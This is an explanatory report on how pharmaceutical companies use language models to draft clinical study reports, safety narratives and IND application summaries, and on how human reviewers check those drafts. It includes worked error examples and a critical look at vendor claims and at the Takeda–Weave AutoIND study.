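# Human oversight of AI in medical writing: accuracy, responsibility and ethics in pharmaceutical documents

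## What medical writers produce, who answers for it, and how AI drafts it

Medical writing is the preparation of documents about medicines and the clinical trials that test them. Drug companies employ medical writers, or hire them from agencies, to turn data and scientific judgement into text that a regulator, doctor or patient can use. Regulatory writers are medical writers who write for drug regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Since about 2023, companies have been trying to produce first drafts with generative AI, software that creates new text from instructions and source material. In this field it is nearly always a large language model, which is trained on a large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Only people can sign a document or answer for it. Their part is usually called "human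 oversight", although the phrase covers several different jobs.

### The documents and their readers

Medical writers produce documents about a drug from the plan for its first trial until well after its approval. Most of these documents go out in the name of the sponsor, the company or body responsible for a trial or a drug application. Readers differ from one document to the next, and so does the harm a mistake can do.

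| Document | Main readers | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol: the plan of a trial | Trial doctors, ethics committees, regulators | A hospital gives the wrong dose or enrols a patient whom the drug could harm |
| Clinical study report: the full account of a trial's design, conduct and results | Regulators; writers of later documents | Regulators misjudge a benefit or a risk |
| Safety narrative: the story of one patient's death or other serious event | Safety physicians at the sponsor and the regulator | A wrong date makes a drug reaction look like a coincidence |
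| Application summaries: the evidence from all of a drug's studies, drawn together | Regulators who decide on approval | A wrong claim reaches the product label |
| Lay summary: a trial's results in plain language | Trial participants and the public | Patients expect a benefit that the trial did not show |
| Journal article | Doctors, researchers, authors of treatment guidelines | Doctors prescribe on a false finding, and later articles repeat it |
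| Manufacturing procedure: instructions for making or testing a drug | Plant staff and inspectors | A batch leaves the plant at the wrong strength |

Errors also carry over from one document to the next, because writers build later documents from earlier ones. Employees of Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and the software vendor Yseop give an example in Applied Clinical Trials' *How Medical Writing and Regulatory Affairs Professionals Can Embrace and Deploy Generative AI* (2025). A company runs separate laboratory and clinical studies to learn whether a new drug changes the way the body handles other drugs, and each study gets its own report. Writers then combine the results in a summary and critically assess the evidence in an overview. The label's section on drug interactions is based on that work, but a doctor who checks it for a dangerous combination sees only the label.

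### One study report, from table to signature

The clinical study report has had a common international format since the 1990s, when regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on the ICH E3 guideline through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The American text is FDA's *Guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). The European regulator, EMA, has a page for the guideline, *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*, with an accompanying set of questions and answers. FDA published the guideline as its current thinking, which is not legally binding, but a sponsor that departs from it should expect questions.

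Suppose 100 patients in a trial take a new blood-pressure drug and 100 take a placebo. After the last visit, data managers clean and lock the database. Statisticians then run the planned analyses and give the writer tables, figures and listings (data set out patient by patient). One table shows headache in 18 patients on the drug and 11 on placebo. It also shows raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, in 6 patients on the drug and 1 on placebo. A listing shows that two of those six stopped treatment because of the liver finding.

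The writer has usually prepared the introduction and methods from the protocol by then, and now adds the results. Much of this is transcription, but describing the two patients who stopped treatment takes particular care. Under the guideline, any adverse event that led to withdrawal of the drug counts as significant, and the sponsor must list it separately. If the sponsor judges such an event to be of special clinical interest, the report should also include a narrative. FDA lists what belongs in the narrative, including the course of the event and its timing relative to the drug, relevant laboratory values, whether and when the patient stopped the drug, and the investigator's opinion on the cause. The writer has to gather these facts from several places and put them in an order that a physician can follow.

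Then the draft goes to the study team. The statistician checks whether the text matches the analysis, the physician checks whether the medical interpretation is right, and other specialists check their own parts. Their comments often contradict one another, and the writer revises the draft, sometimes through several rounds.

A quality control check is a separate step in which someone, usually not the writer, compares the draft with its source documents and records the results. Source documents are the tables, listings, protocols and study reports that support the draft's statements. The writer marks each statement about data with its source. For example, "6 patients (6%)" is marked with a reference to the liver table, and the checker opens the table to compare the figures. An article in Applied Clinical Trials describes this step as a common bottleneck for submissions. It reports that going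 from final tables to an approved report took 8 to 15 weeks in 2013 and 6 to 15 weeks in a recent survey of five global companies, so the time changed little despite a decade of better templates and software.

The article blames writing habits more than the tools. Teams copy protocol details into the report and repeat in sentences what the tables already contain, and each repeated number is one more thing to check. The article argues that a model that learns from such reports will only produce the same volume of text faster, and the team will then spend weeks reviewing it. This caution is notable because one of the three authors works for a company that sells drafting software. Shorter reports that refer readers to the tables, as the article recommends, would reduce the opportunities for error whether a person or a model drafts them.

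### Who signs, and what the signature attests

The title page of a finished study report names the sponsor's signatory, who is responsible for the report within the company. One appendix lists the authors, including the responsible biostatistician. Another is signed by the principal or coordinating investigator, a doctor who led the trial, if the regulator requires it, and otherwise by the sponsor's responsible medical officer. On the guideline's sample form, signers declare that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it accurately describes how the study ran and what it found. The declaration does not require them to have checked every number in the report.

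When the sponsor applies to sell the drug in the United States, it submits the study reports with the rest of the application, and a further signature, on Form FDA 356h, covers the whole. Federal regulation requires the applicant, or its attorney, agent or other authorized official, to sign (eCFR). On the October 2005 version of the form, *Application to Market a New Drug, Biologic, or an Antibiotic Drug* (FDA, 2005), the signer certifies that the data and information "have been reviewed" and are, to the best of the signer's knowledge, "true and accurate". The form also carries a warning that a willfully false statement is a crime. FDA has since revised the form, and its instructions (FDA, 2024) require a new form with each submission and the name of a "responsible official", who certifies compliance with the applicable laws and regulations. A signer with no residence or place of business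 in the United States needs a countersignature from someone who has one.

The phrase "have been reviewed" leaves open who did the reviewing. For animal drugs, FDA's *Certifications for New Animal Drug Submissions and Applications* (2023) has the signer certify having reviewed the submission personally or having "received assurances from qualified personnel". That policy does not apply to human medicines, but an application for a human drug can run to many thousands of pages, and it is hard to see how one official could sign for it without similar assurances. In the same policy, FDA calls the certificate critical because its reviewers rely on the accuracy of what sponsors submit.

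The criminal provision behind the warning covers only people who make a false or fraudulent statement "knowingly and willingly", according to a 2025 FDA notice on medical device exports. It does not cover a wrong number that a whole team honestly missed. An official who signs the certificate knowing that nobody checked an AI draft is in a worse position, because the certificate states that a review took place.

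### How a language model drafts from supplied documents

Software wrote parts of these documents before language models arrived. Medical Writing's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), an issue of the European Medical Writers Association's journal, divided the tools then available into those that generate text from data and those that reuse text from approved sources. It also described programs for safety narratives, which are useful in trials that need more than a hundred of them. These programs fill gaps in prewritten sentences with data from the trial database, so they cannot invent an event. In the guest editors' experience, writers still had substantial work to do before the result read as a coherent case, and often had to add facts from safety forms outside the database.

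A language model doesn't use the fixed sentences, so the guarantee they provided is lost. Drafting the safety section of the invented trial would typically go like this.

1. Extraction. Software converts the protocol, tables and listings into text or structured data that a model can take as input. Tables are fragile here, because their meaning depends on the alignment of rows and columns. If the conversion loses the column headings, the model receives a 6 and a 1 with no sign of which belongs to the placebo group.
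2. Retrieval. The source package is often too long to supply whole, so the software searches it for passages that bear on the section at hand and passes on only those. If the search misses the listing with the two patients who stopped treatment, the model has no access to them.
3. Prompt. The software joins the passages to instructions, for example to summarize adverse events in the past tense, compare the two groups and use only the supplied sources.
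4. Template. A fixed outline supplies the headings and perhaps some standard sentences, so that the output fits the company's format.
5. Output. The model produces the text piece by piece. At each step it computes which continuations are probable, given the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and one of them becomes the next piece.

A draft can read well and be wrong because the last step computes what is probable instead of looking facts up in a table. With the liver table in the prompt, "6 patients" is a very probable continuation, and the model will mostly get it right. But "most events were mild and resolved without treatment" is also probable, whether or not the table supports it, because many study reports contain a similar sentence. A human writer who lacks a fact tends to leave a gap or a query in the margin. A model may do the same if prompted to, but a reader cannot count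 on it.

In their review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Sara Heydari and Zohreh Sadat Alavi (2026) write that a fluent, coherent answer is not necessarily accurate, and that researchers do not yet fully understand what causes these errors. Their evidence base is thin, since only five of the 21 sources they included were empirical studies, and none of those five concerned drug applications.

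Two of the five studies bear on drafting from documents. In a urology experiment with 150 questions, Sriram and colleagues found that a system with retrieval gave better answers than the same kind of model without it in 88.5% of cases, and that it declined to describe an invented disease. Kim and colleagues traced more than 64% of the medical errors they studied to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Both studies date from 2025 and tested models that newer ones have overtaken, so the percentages may be well out of date. The distinction between missing knowledge and faulty reasoning is more likely to last. Supplying the right table gives the model facts it would otherwise lack, but it helps less when the model draws a wrong inference from a table it already has.

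### The kinds of error

Researchers call many of these failures "hallucinations", but Heydari and Alavi found no agreed definition. Some authors mean only invented content, while others include faulty reasoning and false citations. When checking a document, it is more useful to distinguish the kinds of failure, because different people catch them by different means. The invented trial can illustrate each kind.

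A fabrication is a statement, number or reference that a model produces without support in its sources. For example, a draft might say "liver enzymes returned to normal in all six patients" when no listing includes post-treatment values. Even if the sentence is true, it is a fabrication in a study report because nobody can trace it to the data. A wrong number is a simpler error. If the draft swaps the drug and placebo columns and reports headache in 11 patients on the drug and 18 on placebo, a drug that seems to cause headaches will seem to prevent them.

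An omission leaves out something the reader needs, as when the draft reports the six liver cases correctly but doesn't mention that two of the patients stopped treatment. A misinterpretation draws the wrong conclusion from correct figures. Six cases against one, in groups of 100, is weak evidence of harm that falls short of conventional statistical significance. A draft that concludes "the drug had no effect on the liver" wrongly treats this result as evidence of safety.

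Misplaced emphasis is the hardest error to prove. If a draft opens with a long account of mild headaches and mentions a liver finding only in the last clause of the paragraph, a busy reader comes away with the wrong idea of the drug, even though every statement is correct.

Human writers make all of these mistakes too, and ordinary checks catch some of them more reliably than others. A checker who goes from statement to source will find the swapped columns, and will probably find the fabrication, because the reference leads to no supporting data. Even a careful checker can miss the omission this way, because there is no statement to check. To find it, the checker has to start from the listing and look for what the text leaves out. Catching misinterpretation and misplaced emphasis takes a physician or statistician who is willing to disagree with a well-written paragraph.

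### Three meanings of human oversight

Companies often describe their use of AI as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person must review AI output before it is used. The term doesn't specify how closely the person checks the output or what happens if the person is wrong. People use "oversight" to mean three different things.

One kind of oversight is reviewing the text, which means comparing it with its sources, looking for what is missing and correcting it. Review takes time and knowledge of the trial, and it is the only kind of oversight that can find an error. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and look less hard for its errors.

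The person who approves the document for use decides that it may go to a regulator, a journal or a factory floor. The approver may have read every page or may rely on a record that others have read it. In a drug plant, the law gives this decision to a department called the quality unit.

Being liable means bearing the consequences if the text is false. The sponsor bears most of this liability, and a signer who lies bears some personally. Journals hold the named authors responsible in a comparable way. No one can transfer liability to a model, and a company that hires an agency or buys software is still liable.

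In a small company one person might do all three. In a large one they fall to different people, as the animal-drug certificate allows. Suppose the draft with the missing patients goes through the invented company. The checker confirms every number in it, the medical officer reads and signs it, and the responsible official certifies the application on their assurances. Months later an FDA reviewer, reading the patient listings in the appendix, finds two people who stopped treatment with raised liver enzymes and whom the text never mentions. The agency will ask the sponsor about the omission, and the sponsor cannot answer by blaming the software.

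## Clinical study reports: how companies divide the work between AI and writers

How easily a company overlooks something like those two patients depends partly on what it leaves to software and on who reads the result. Public accounts of the practice in 2025 and 2026 come from sponsors, software vendors and contract research organisations, which run trials and write documents for sponsors. Most describe much the same arrangement, in which software drafts the report from the trial's documents, a medical writer corrects the draft, and the study team reviews it as before.

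Writing departments were already preparing for this in 2023, when the American Medical Writers Association surveyed people who lead or train writing teams. *Understanding the Impact of Technology on Medical Writing* (Rutkowski, Shapiro and Sheppard, 2024) reports that 65% of respondents were using technology of some kind and 95% planned to introduce authoring tools. They cared most about the quality and accuracy of AI output and least about transparency and disclosure. Merck (2025) reports that it submitted its first study reports written with a generative AI platform less than two years after the survey.

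### From source files to a finished draft

Pickett and de Langsdorff (2025), who work for the software vendor Yseop, give the most detailed description of the workflow. The workflow starts before the database is locked, when there are no final results yet. The writer gathers the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, the company's template and a set of trial-run tables, which may be empty or hold provisional data. If the software needs it, the writer converts the tables so that every number is labelled. For example, a mean age of 65 in the placebo group is labelled "years", "age", "mean age" and "placebo".

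The writer then checks which source feeds which section and generates the parts that don't depend on results, such as the introduction and the study design. The team reviews and locks these while the trial is finishing. The team also agrees on how the software should treat each results table, for instance whether to describe it or to compare the groups. Once the final data arrive, the writer generates the sections on participants and safety. For the efficacy sections, the writer matches each table to one of the trial's endpoints (the outcomes it set out to measure), and the software produces text using the analysis plan as context. The team reviews and locks these sections too.

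Two kinds of software may share this work. Rule-based programs put values from the data into fixed sentences, and Pickett and de Langsdorff credit them with complete data accuracy. That is a vendor's claim, and it can hold only if the table is right and someone has linked it to the right sentence. Generative models produce freer text or summarize what the rules have produced. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes iRAP, a tool that combines the two at Merck (called MSD outside the United States and Canada). Rules extract the study data, and a language model writes from a library of prepared prompts. ICON's *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* reports that writers at the contract research organisation use a separate template for each sponsor, because clients differ in their conventions and tone.

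iRAP drafts 14 sections of the clinical study report, including ones that need judgement, such as the efficacy results and the conclusions. Writers apply their judgement afterwards, when they correct the draft.

### Patient narratives

Companies used rule-based programs to write safety narratives before they used language models, and the programs reduced checking. Cobb and Haycock (2023), two writers at ICON, note that one study report can need 1,000 narratives or more. When writers copied the data from listings by hand, someone had to check every item for copying mistakes. With the programs, only the details that writers had added by hand needed that check. Cobb and Haycock expected AI to save no time on the medical review, and thought the programmed method still suited such repetitive documents.

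A language model can also draw on safety forms from outside the trial database, but it may word each case differently, which removes the reason for skipping the item-by-item check. A member of the writing team at Eli Lilly, a Yseop client, put the old method at four hours or more per narrative, and a Yseop vice president told Buntz (2025), in *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI*, that its software now generates narratives in seconds. The vendor's figure covers only generation, not checking. If a physician spends only ten minutes on each of 1,000 narratives, the reading still takes more than 160 hours.

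### Checking one paragraph against its table

An invented example shows what the writer and the checker do with a generated paragraph. A trial tests a tablet meant to prevent migraine. It randomly assigns 126 patients to the drug and 84 to placebo, but six patients in the drug group and four in the placebo group never take a dose. The safety table covers everyone who took at least one dose.

| Patients with: | Drug (120 patients) | Placebo (80 patients) |
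|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 72 (60%) | 44 (55%) |
| Nausea | 24 (20%) | 20 (25%) |
| Dizziness | 18 (15%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Fainting | 6 (5%) | 0 |
| An adverse event that led them to stop treatment | 9 (7.5%) | 2 (2.5%) |

The model produces this:

> The drug was generally well tolerated. Among all randomized patients, 72 (60%) on the drug and 44 (55%) on placebo had at least one adverse event. Nausea was the most common event and was more frequent on the drug (24 patients) than on placebo (20 patients). Dizziness occurred in 16 patients (15%) on the drug and 6 (7.5%) on placebo. Adverse events led 12.5% of patients on the drug and 4.5% on placebo to stop treatment.

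The plain numbers are the easiest to check. Dizziness affected 18 patients on the drug, not 16. The percentage beside the count shows the mistake, since 16 out of 120 would be 13%.

The last sentence uses the wrong denominators. Nine of 120 patients stopped the drug because of an adverse event, which is 7.5%. The draft's 12.5% comes from dividing nine by 72, the number of patients who had any adverse event. The placebo figure has the same error, so both treatments look harder to tolerate than they were.

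The trial population is also wrong. "All randomized patients" would include the ten who never took a dose, but the table leaves them out. Regulators care about this because counting people who never took the drug makes its side effects look less common.

The sentence on nausea gets the direction of effect wrong, but a checker who only compared numbers would pass it because both counts match the table. More patients had nausea on the drug (24) than on placebo (20), but the drug group was 50% larger. Nausea was therefore less frequent on the drug (20%) than on placebo (25%).

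Fainting is missing. If the prompt asked for the most common events, the model followed the prompt but left out the finding a regulator would most want to see. A reviewer will find the omission only by starting from the table. A physician might also connect the fainting with the dizziness, since a fall in blood pressure can cause both.

That leaves the emphasis. The paragraph opens with a reassurance that no row of the table supports, and then turns to the one event that was less common on the drug. The authors in Applied Clinical Trials would go further than reordering it. They regard any remark that side effects were similar, higher or lower in one group as subjective, and unsuitable for a study report, unless the trial was designed to test that difference. Under their rule the mistaken comparison of nausea would never have been in the draft. A corrected paragraph might read:

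> Of the patients who took at least one dose, 72 of 120 (60%) on the drug and 44 of 80 (55%) on placebo had an adverse event. Six patients (5%) on the drug fainted, and none on placebo did. Dizziness occurred in 18 patients (15%) on the drug and 6 (7.5%) on placebo, and nausea in 24 (20%) on the drug and 20 (25%) on placebo. Nine patients (7.5%) on the drug and 2 (2.5%) on placebo stopped treatment because of an adverse event.

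Software can do some of this checking. The testing firm Resaro examined iRAP for hallucinations, which it defined as unsupported details and misrepresentations or omissions of critical information. A second language model compared each generated paragraph with its source material, and people then reviewed the paragraphs it flagged. AI Verify Foundation reports that the second model was generally reliable, but gives no error rate.

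The test also had a serious gap. It covered only one study report, and because Resaro could not get the original protocol and tables, it reconstructed them from the report iRAP had generated. If iRAP had left fainting out of that report entirely, fainting would also have been missing from the reconstructed source, and the comparison would not have revealed the omission.

### The second reader and the record

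In a 2026 conference talk covered in AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, Joshua Kim said that AI makes it more important for someone other than the writer to do the quality control check. Writers who draft a report by hand learn its data as they go, including why certain numbers look odd, but those who receive a long draft from a model have to work this out afterwards. The model's draft also gives fewer clues about where to look, because models don't hedge as people do when they are unsure. Kim recommends separating drafting from verification and using checklists written for the errors that AI makes.

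Some writers, by contrast, favour less human checking. *From Medical Writer to Medical Editor*, by Schneller, Cuk and colleagues, describes a workshop with writers of benefit dossiers, which are used in Germany to assess what a new drug adds. Participants listed "AI-human verification" in place of the traditional check by two people among the requirements for success. They had helped to develop the tool, and the evidence comes from a workshop and a survey, not a count of errors. For a study report, the change looks unwise, because one careful reader could easily miss the nausea sentence, and the second reader is there to catch such errors.

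Some sections need more attention than others. *Human in the Middle*, by Hullings and White of the drug developer Formation Bio, proposes a framework in which experts fully check safety data and efficacy endpoints but can rely more on automated review for things like internal dashboards. Kim makes a similar distinction within the study report, whose ethics section is mostly standard text.

To reconstruct how a paragraph was written, a company would need the prompt, the model version, the source tables, the generated text, every edit, and the names of the people who reviewed it. Published accounts cover parts of this list. In the workflow that Pickett and de Langsdorff describe, the checker can open the source table and see whether anyone has edited the generated text. Hullings and White want a record of decisions, data reviewed and approvals. Yseop told Buntz that it manages the prompts centrally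 and that source documents and new drafts stay in Veeva, a document system that tracks versions. ICON mentions "audit-ready processes" without listing what they record. Craven (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that a director at the vendor TrialAssure told a 2025 conference that sponsors should be able to tell which parts AI wrote and a person reviewed. This is separate from whether sponsors must tell the regulator.

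The model version belongs on the list because generative models do not reliably give the same output twice, and an update can change the output further. The version of the tables matters even more. If drafting begins on provisional data, a provisional number can remain in the final report, and only a dated source will show where it came from. But Kim warns that a record detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document.

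### What the companies say they gained

Most of the published figures for time saved come from companies with something to sell. Merck produced its own figures, but the consultancy McKinsey, which helped develop Merck's platform, repeats them in its marketing. Novo Nordisk's figures appear in customer stories by two of its suppliers, Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* and MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*. ICON sells medical writing. Biogen's associate director of medical writing, Xinjiang Wu, described the company's use of AI at the 2025 conference but gave no figure.

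| Company and source | Task timed | Before | After | Review included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck (Merck) | Work on a "fully human reviewed" first draft | 180 hours on average | 80 hours | Yes, up to the first draft |
| Merck (Merck) | Elapsed time to a first draft | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 to 4 days | Not stated |
| Novo Nordisk (Anthropic, vendor) | Producing study documentation | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Apparently not in the 10 minutes |
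| Novo Nordisk (MongoDB, vendor) | Creating a study report | 12 weeks | 10 minutes | Apparently not in the 10 minutes |
| ICON (ICON) | Drafting | Not given | About 30% less | No |
| Biogen (Craven) | No figure | – | – | – |

Merck's figure of 80 hours is the most useful here because it includes human review. The platform can produce a draft in as little as five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours must be people's work. Eighty hours is ten working days for one person, so if the same drafts were ready in three or four days, several people must have worked on each. Merck also reports that errors in its drafts fell by half, but does not say how many errors there were or how many studies it compared.

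The ten-minute figure from Novo Nordisk is hard to compare with the old process. Anthropic describes that process as months of writing, reviews, rewrites and approvals, while the ten minutes seem to cover only generating the text that people then review. A Novo Nordisk director's statement that writing time fell by 90% is a fairer comparison, though it doesn't include the number of hours. Anthropic also reports that staff writers used to average 2.3 study reports a year, but not how many they finish now, which would be a better measure of the gain than the ten minutes.

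The more modest claims are similar. ICON's 30% is based on "internal experience", and Yseop's vice president also put the typical gain in drafting a study report at about 30%, with 50% to 70% possible. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *AI in Regulatory Medical Writing* (2025) advertises a 45% to 70% cut in "document cycle time" but gives no baseline. Takeda had only a forecast for study reports, though it later ran a measured drafting study on a different kind of document with the software company Weave. Takeda's *Aiming to Enhance Regulatory Submissions with GenAI* says that analysis and tabulation that took writers 20 weeks on average could "likely be cut in half".

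### Confidential data

A study report contains unpublished results and, in its narratives and listings, details of individual patients' illnesses. A writer who pastes it into a public chatbot may expose both. Pickett and de Langsdorff list data security as a weakness of general-purpose tools, though a specialized platform may also require the sponsor to sign a data-sharing agreement with the vendor. Novo Nordisk runs its system through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. A contract research organisation could also let one client's data into another client's report. ICON limits access by role and keeps each study's data separate, which should stop the software from retrieving passages from a competitor's trial.

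These protections also make the tools harder for outsiders to test. Merck's staff took about two weeks to get permission to use trial data for the iRAP test, and Resaro then took about as long to prepare the data and run the test. Even so, Resaro could use only one publicly available trial.

### Training and the loss of drafting practice

Merck trained its teams in prompt engineering and data pipelines. Pickett and de Langsdorff want writers to understand retrieval and the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and to help test new software before its release. These skills help people run the tool, but writers also need knowledge of trials to recognize that a paragraph has left out the fainting, and they have traditionally gained that knowledge by drafting.

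In June 2025, Hamilton, a section editor of the journal *Medical Writing*, raised the problem that new writers are entering the profession just as AI tools are becoming common. Hamilton sees no short cut to the knowledge needed to write clinical documents, and says the experienced writer remains the "back stop" for every draft. For beginners, Hamilton recommends the CORE Reference, a free manual on writing study reports.

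Pickett and de Langsdorff are more optimistic. They expect writing roles to become more senior, because judging generated text takes more expertise, while junior writers use AI for the repetitive work. They don't explain where the next senior writers will get that expertise. Losing some of the practice surely does no harm, since repeatedly copying lab values into narratives teaches very little. Writing a safety section teaches more, because the writer has to decide which rows of the table matter. Nobody in these accounts has measured whether writers who start with AI become worse at finding errors. Until someone does, companies could have trainees draft some sections themselves before they see the model's version, though this would give up some of the time saved.

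### Whether faster drafts make faster submissions

The first draft takes up only part of the 6 to 15 weeks between final tables and an approved report. Merck saves roughly two weeks on the first draft, so a twelve-week report would take about ten if nothing else changed. An article in Applied Clinical Trials predicts that the time saved on first drafts will "remain modest" unless companies change what they write. *Beyond Faster Drafts*, a white paper from Thermo Fisher's clinical research business, PPD, warns in its Clinical Leader summary that adding AI to an unchanged process leaves the same review bottlenecks and handoffs in place, although Thermo Fisher advertises large cuts in cycle time.

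Supporters reply that better drafts shorten the reviews too. Anthropic reports that Novo Nordisk's review cycles have halved, and ICON expects fewer comments and revisions. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* puts the whole process at five to eight weeks instead of eight to 14, with accuracy of 98% or more. McKinsey's figures would answer the objection if they held up, but the firm sells this kind of project, and it is unclear what the 98% refers to. If it means that 98% of statements are accurate, a report with 2,000 statements could still contain 40 errors that somebody has to find.

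Another reply is that writers can finish and lock the methods sections before the results arrive. This takes work out of the critical weeks, though a team could do much of it without AI. ICON says the time saved in drafting can go into interpretation and closer review. That may well be the best use of it, but it would improve the report without necessarily bringing the submission date forward.

The vendors' advice on the length of reports has also shifted. In January 2025, Vanessa de Langsdorff of Yseop and two co-authors wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that they wanted fewer numbers in the text, so that there would be less to check. By September, de Langsdorff and Pickett were arguing that the text should include enough key data to make sense on its own, partly because regulators have begun to use AI that may struggle with tables. Software can link each of those numbers to its source, but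 every extra sentence could still mislead, as the nausea sentence did.

People who work in regulatory departments have become more doubtful about quick gains from AI. In a January 2025 survey by the consultancy Gens & Associates, 22% of respondents thought near-term expectations of AI were too high. By autumn 2026 the share had risen to 85%, Schell reports in *Regulatory's AI Payoff Is Showing Up In The Least Glamorous Places*. The latest survey had only 48 participants and covered regulatory work in general. Steve Gens, who runs the firm, doesn't see the result as a sign of failure and thinks two years of pilots have taught people what works.

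Better measurements would settle much of this. A white paper by the contract research organisation IQVIA, summarized in Clinical Leader's *From AI Pilot To Regulatory Impact*, advises sponsors to measure how long the existing work takes before they expand a pilot. For study reports, that would mean recording the weeks from final tables to approval, the hours spent by everyone, including reviewers, and the errors found after the first draft.

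## Drug application summaries: the Takeda and Weave drafting study

Before a company can test a new drug in people in the United States, it must file an Investigational New Drug (IND) application with FDA. Much of the application concerns nonclinical studies, which are done in the laboratory and in animals. Each study has its own report, and writers condense these reports into summaries that help FDA's reviewers decide whether the proposed first dose is safe. The summaries are harder to draft than a study report because the writer has to weigh dozens of studies and decide which findings matter. Biogen, which already uses generative AI for study reports, described application summaries as something to attempt later, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

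In a study published in September 2025, Takeda and Weave Bio, a company that sells AI software for regulatory documents, tried using AI to draft drug application summaries. The headline result was a 97% cut in the time needed for a first draft, but the study's account of the drafts' flaws is more informative.

### Two past applications, drafted again

The researchers gave AutoIND, Weave's drafting tool, the source reports from two past Takeda applications for the same type of drug. AutoIND ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. For each application, it drafted three summaries: pharmacology (what the drug does to the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes the drug) and toxicology.

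| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 61 | 58 |
| Source pages | 18,870 | 11,425 |
| AutoIND's drafting time, recorded | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Human drafting time, estimated | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.58% | 77.85% |

Regulatory writers with at least six years' experience estimated the manual drafting time from summaries that FDA had already cleared; nobody timed the work. The estimate is rough, since it is the same for both applications although the second had 40% fewer source pages. But even if manual drafting had taken only 50 hours, AutoIND would still have cut the time by more than 90%.

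For quality, an assessor with a background in regulatory writing scored the drafts in seven categories: correctness, completeness, conciseness, consistency, clarity, redundancy and emphasis. Each category had several sub-criteria, and each sub-criterion received 0 to 3 points. The score is a simple percentage:

score = 100 × points awarded ÷ (3 × number of sub-criteria)

For example, a category whose five sub-criteria scored 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would get 11 of 15 points, or 73%. Full marks mean a document is ready to submit, so the scores measure how far AutoIND's drafts were from a finished summary. They don't show whether a person's first draft would have been closer.

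Correctness scored highest, at above 89%. Sub-criteria can earn partial credit, so this is not the percentage of statements that were true. Emphasis in the toxicology summaries scored lowest, at 6.7% (equivalent to one point out of 15) in the first application and 37% in the second. These low scores are especially concerning because reviewers look in the toxicology summary for reasons not to let the trial start.

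### What was wrong with the drafts

The detailed comments describe recurring faults in every category, and the researchers recommend a human correction for each.

| Category | Faults in the drafts | What the writer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Misread results and wrong numbers | Check each number against its report and reread the result in context |
| Completeness | Missing study-design details and important results | Return to the source reports and add them |
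| Conciseness | Three to five times the length of expert text, with recipes for buffer solutions and equipment specifications | Cut standard text and needless detail |
| Consistency | Several names for one compound, and animal species in a random order | Choose one term and one format |
| Clarity | Results placed before methods, and errors in units | Reorder the section and simplify its sentences |
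| Redundancy | Identical lists of endpoints in consecutive paragraphs | Merge the lists |
| Emphasis | Long methods and thin results, sometimes without data from the control group | Shorten the methods and bring the main findings forward |

A competent editor can merge two identical lists without knowing much about the drug. Restoring a missing control group is slower, because the writer has to notice the gap and then find the right page among thousands. Correcting emphasis takes a toxicologist's judgement. For example, AutoIND's drafts used phrases such as "at higher doses" where a reviewer needs figures. Suppose rats received 10, 30 or 100 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and liver damage appeared in none of ten rats at the lowest dose, one at the middle dose and seven at the highest. "Liver damage occurred at higher doses" is true, but the reader can't tell whether 30 mg caused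 harm, and the choice of a safe starting dose may depend on that one rat.

The paper describes two of its percentages incorrectly. Of 156 comments on clarity, 32% concerned structure. The discussion calls this a "32% failure rate" in the logical flow of the text, but a share of comments is not a failure rate. The paper also reports that 35% of documents lacked essential elements of study design. AutoIND wrote only six summaries, and no whole number out of six comes to 35%, so the figure must describe something else, perhaps individual study descriptions.

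In their comments on consistency, the researchers report that AutoIND called the same compound a "GIPR agonist" in one place and a "GIP receptor analogue" in another. This is evidence against their argument that AI drafting gives an application a more uniform voice than a large team of writers can. They also suggest using the tool to train junior writers, which seems unwise while its drafts put results before methods.

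### The claim of no critical errors

The study defined a critical regulatory error as a misrepresentation or omission likely to alter a regulator's interpretation. Both of its examples relate to the first human dose.

One example is an incorrect NOAEL (no-observed-adverse-effect level), the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect. Companies use it to work out a safe first dose for people. The other example is leaving out the dose-formulation analysis, in which a laboratory measures how much drug the animals' doses actually contained. Good laboratory practice (GLP), the quality rules for safety studies, requires this analysis. If the rats in the example were meant to receive 30 mg but the mixture was at half strength, they received 15 mg, and a human dose based on 30 mg would be twice what the data support.

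The researchers reported finding no critical errors, yet in their discussion they wrote that AutoIND had a "100% failure rate" for elements such as dose-formulation analysis in GLP studies. Leaving out that analysis is one of the two examples they gave of a critical error. They also wrote that the tool assigned NOAELs to test-tube studies, where the term makes no sense because no animal received a dose. A toxicologist would spot that mistake at once, but the missing analysis is easier to overlook.

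By the study's stated definition, the drafts contained critical errors, and a company deciding how much checking such drafts need should assume so. A more charitable reading is possible, because FDA also receives the full study reports, where a reviewer could still find the analysis, and the experts who examined the drafts thought that no single error would necessarily have put regulatory acceptance at risk. But this reading applies a looser test than the study's definition.

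The scoring also depends on one person's judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. They describe the assessor as blinded but call the tool's habits "immediately identifiable" as AI writing, so the blinding can't have done much to hide which drafts were the tool's. They credit the expert analysis to one co-author, a consultant with no shares in either company. The other authors either work for Weave and own Weave shares or own shares in Takeda, and the two companies paid for the study. The researchers deny any commercial bias in the design or analysis. Readers can't verify that, though the researchers did publish most of the evidence against their main finding.

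### The hours after the first draft

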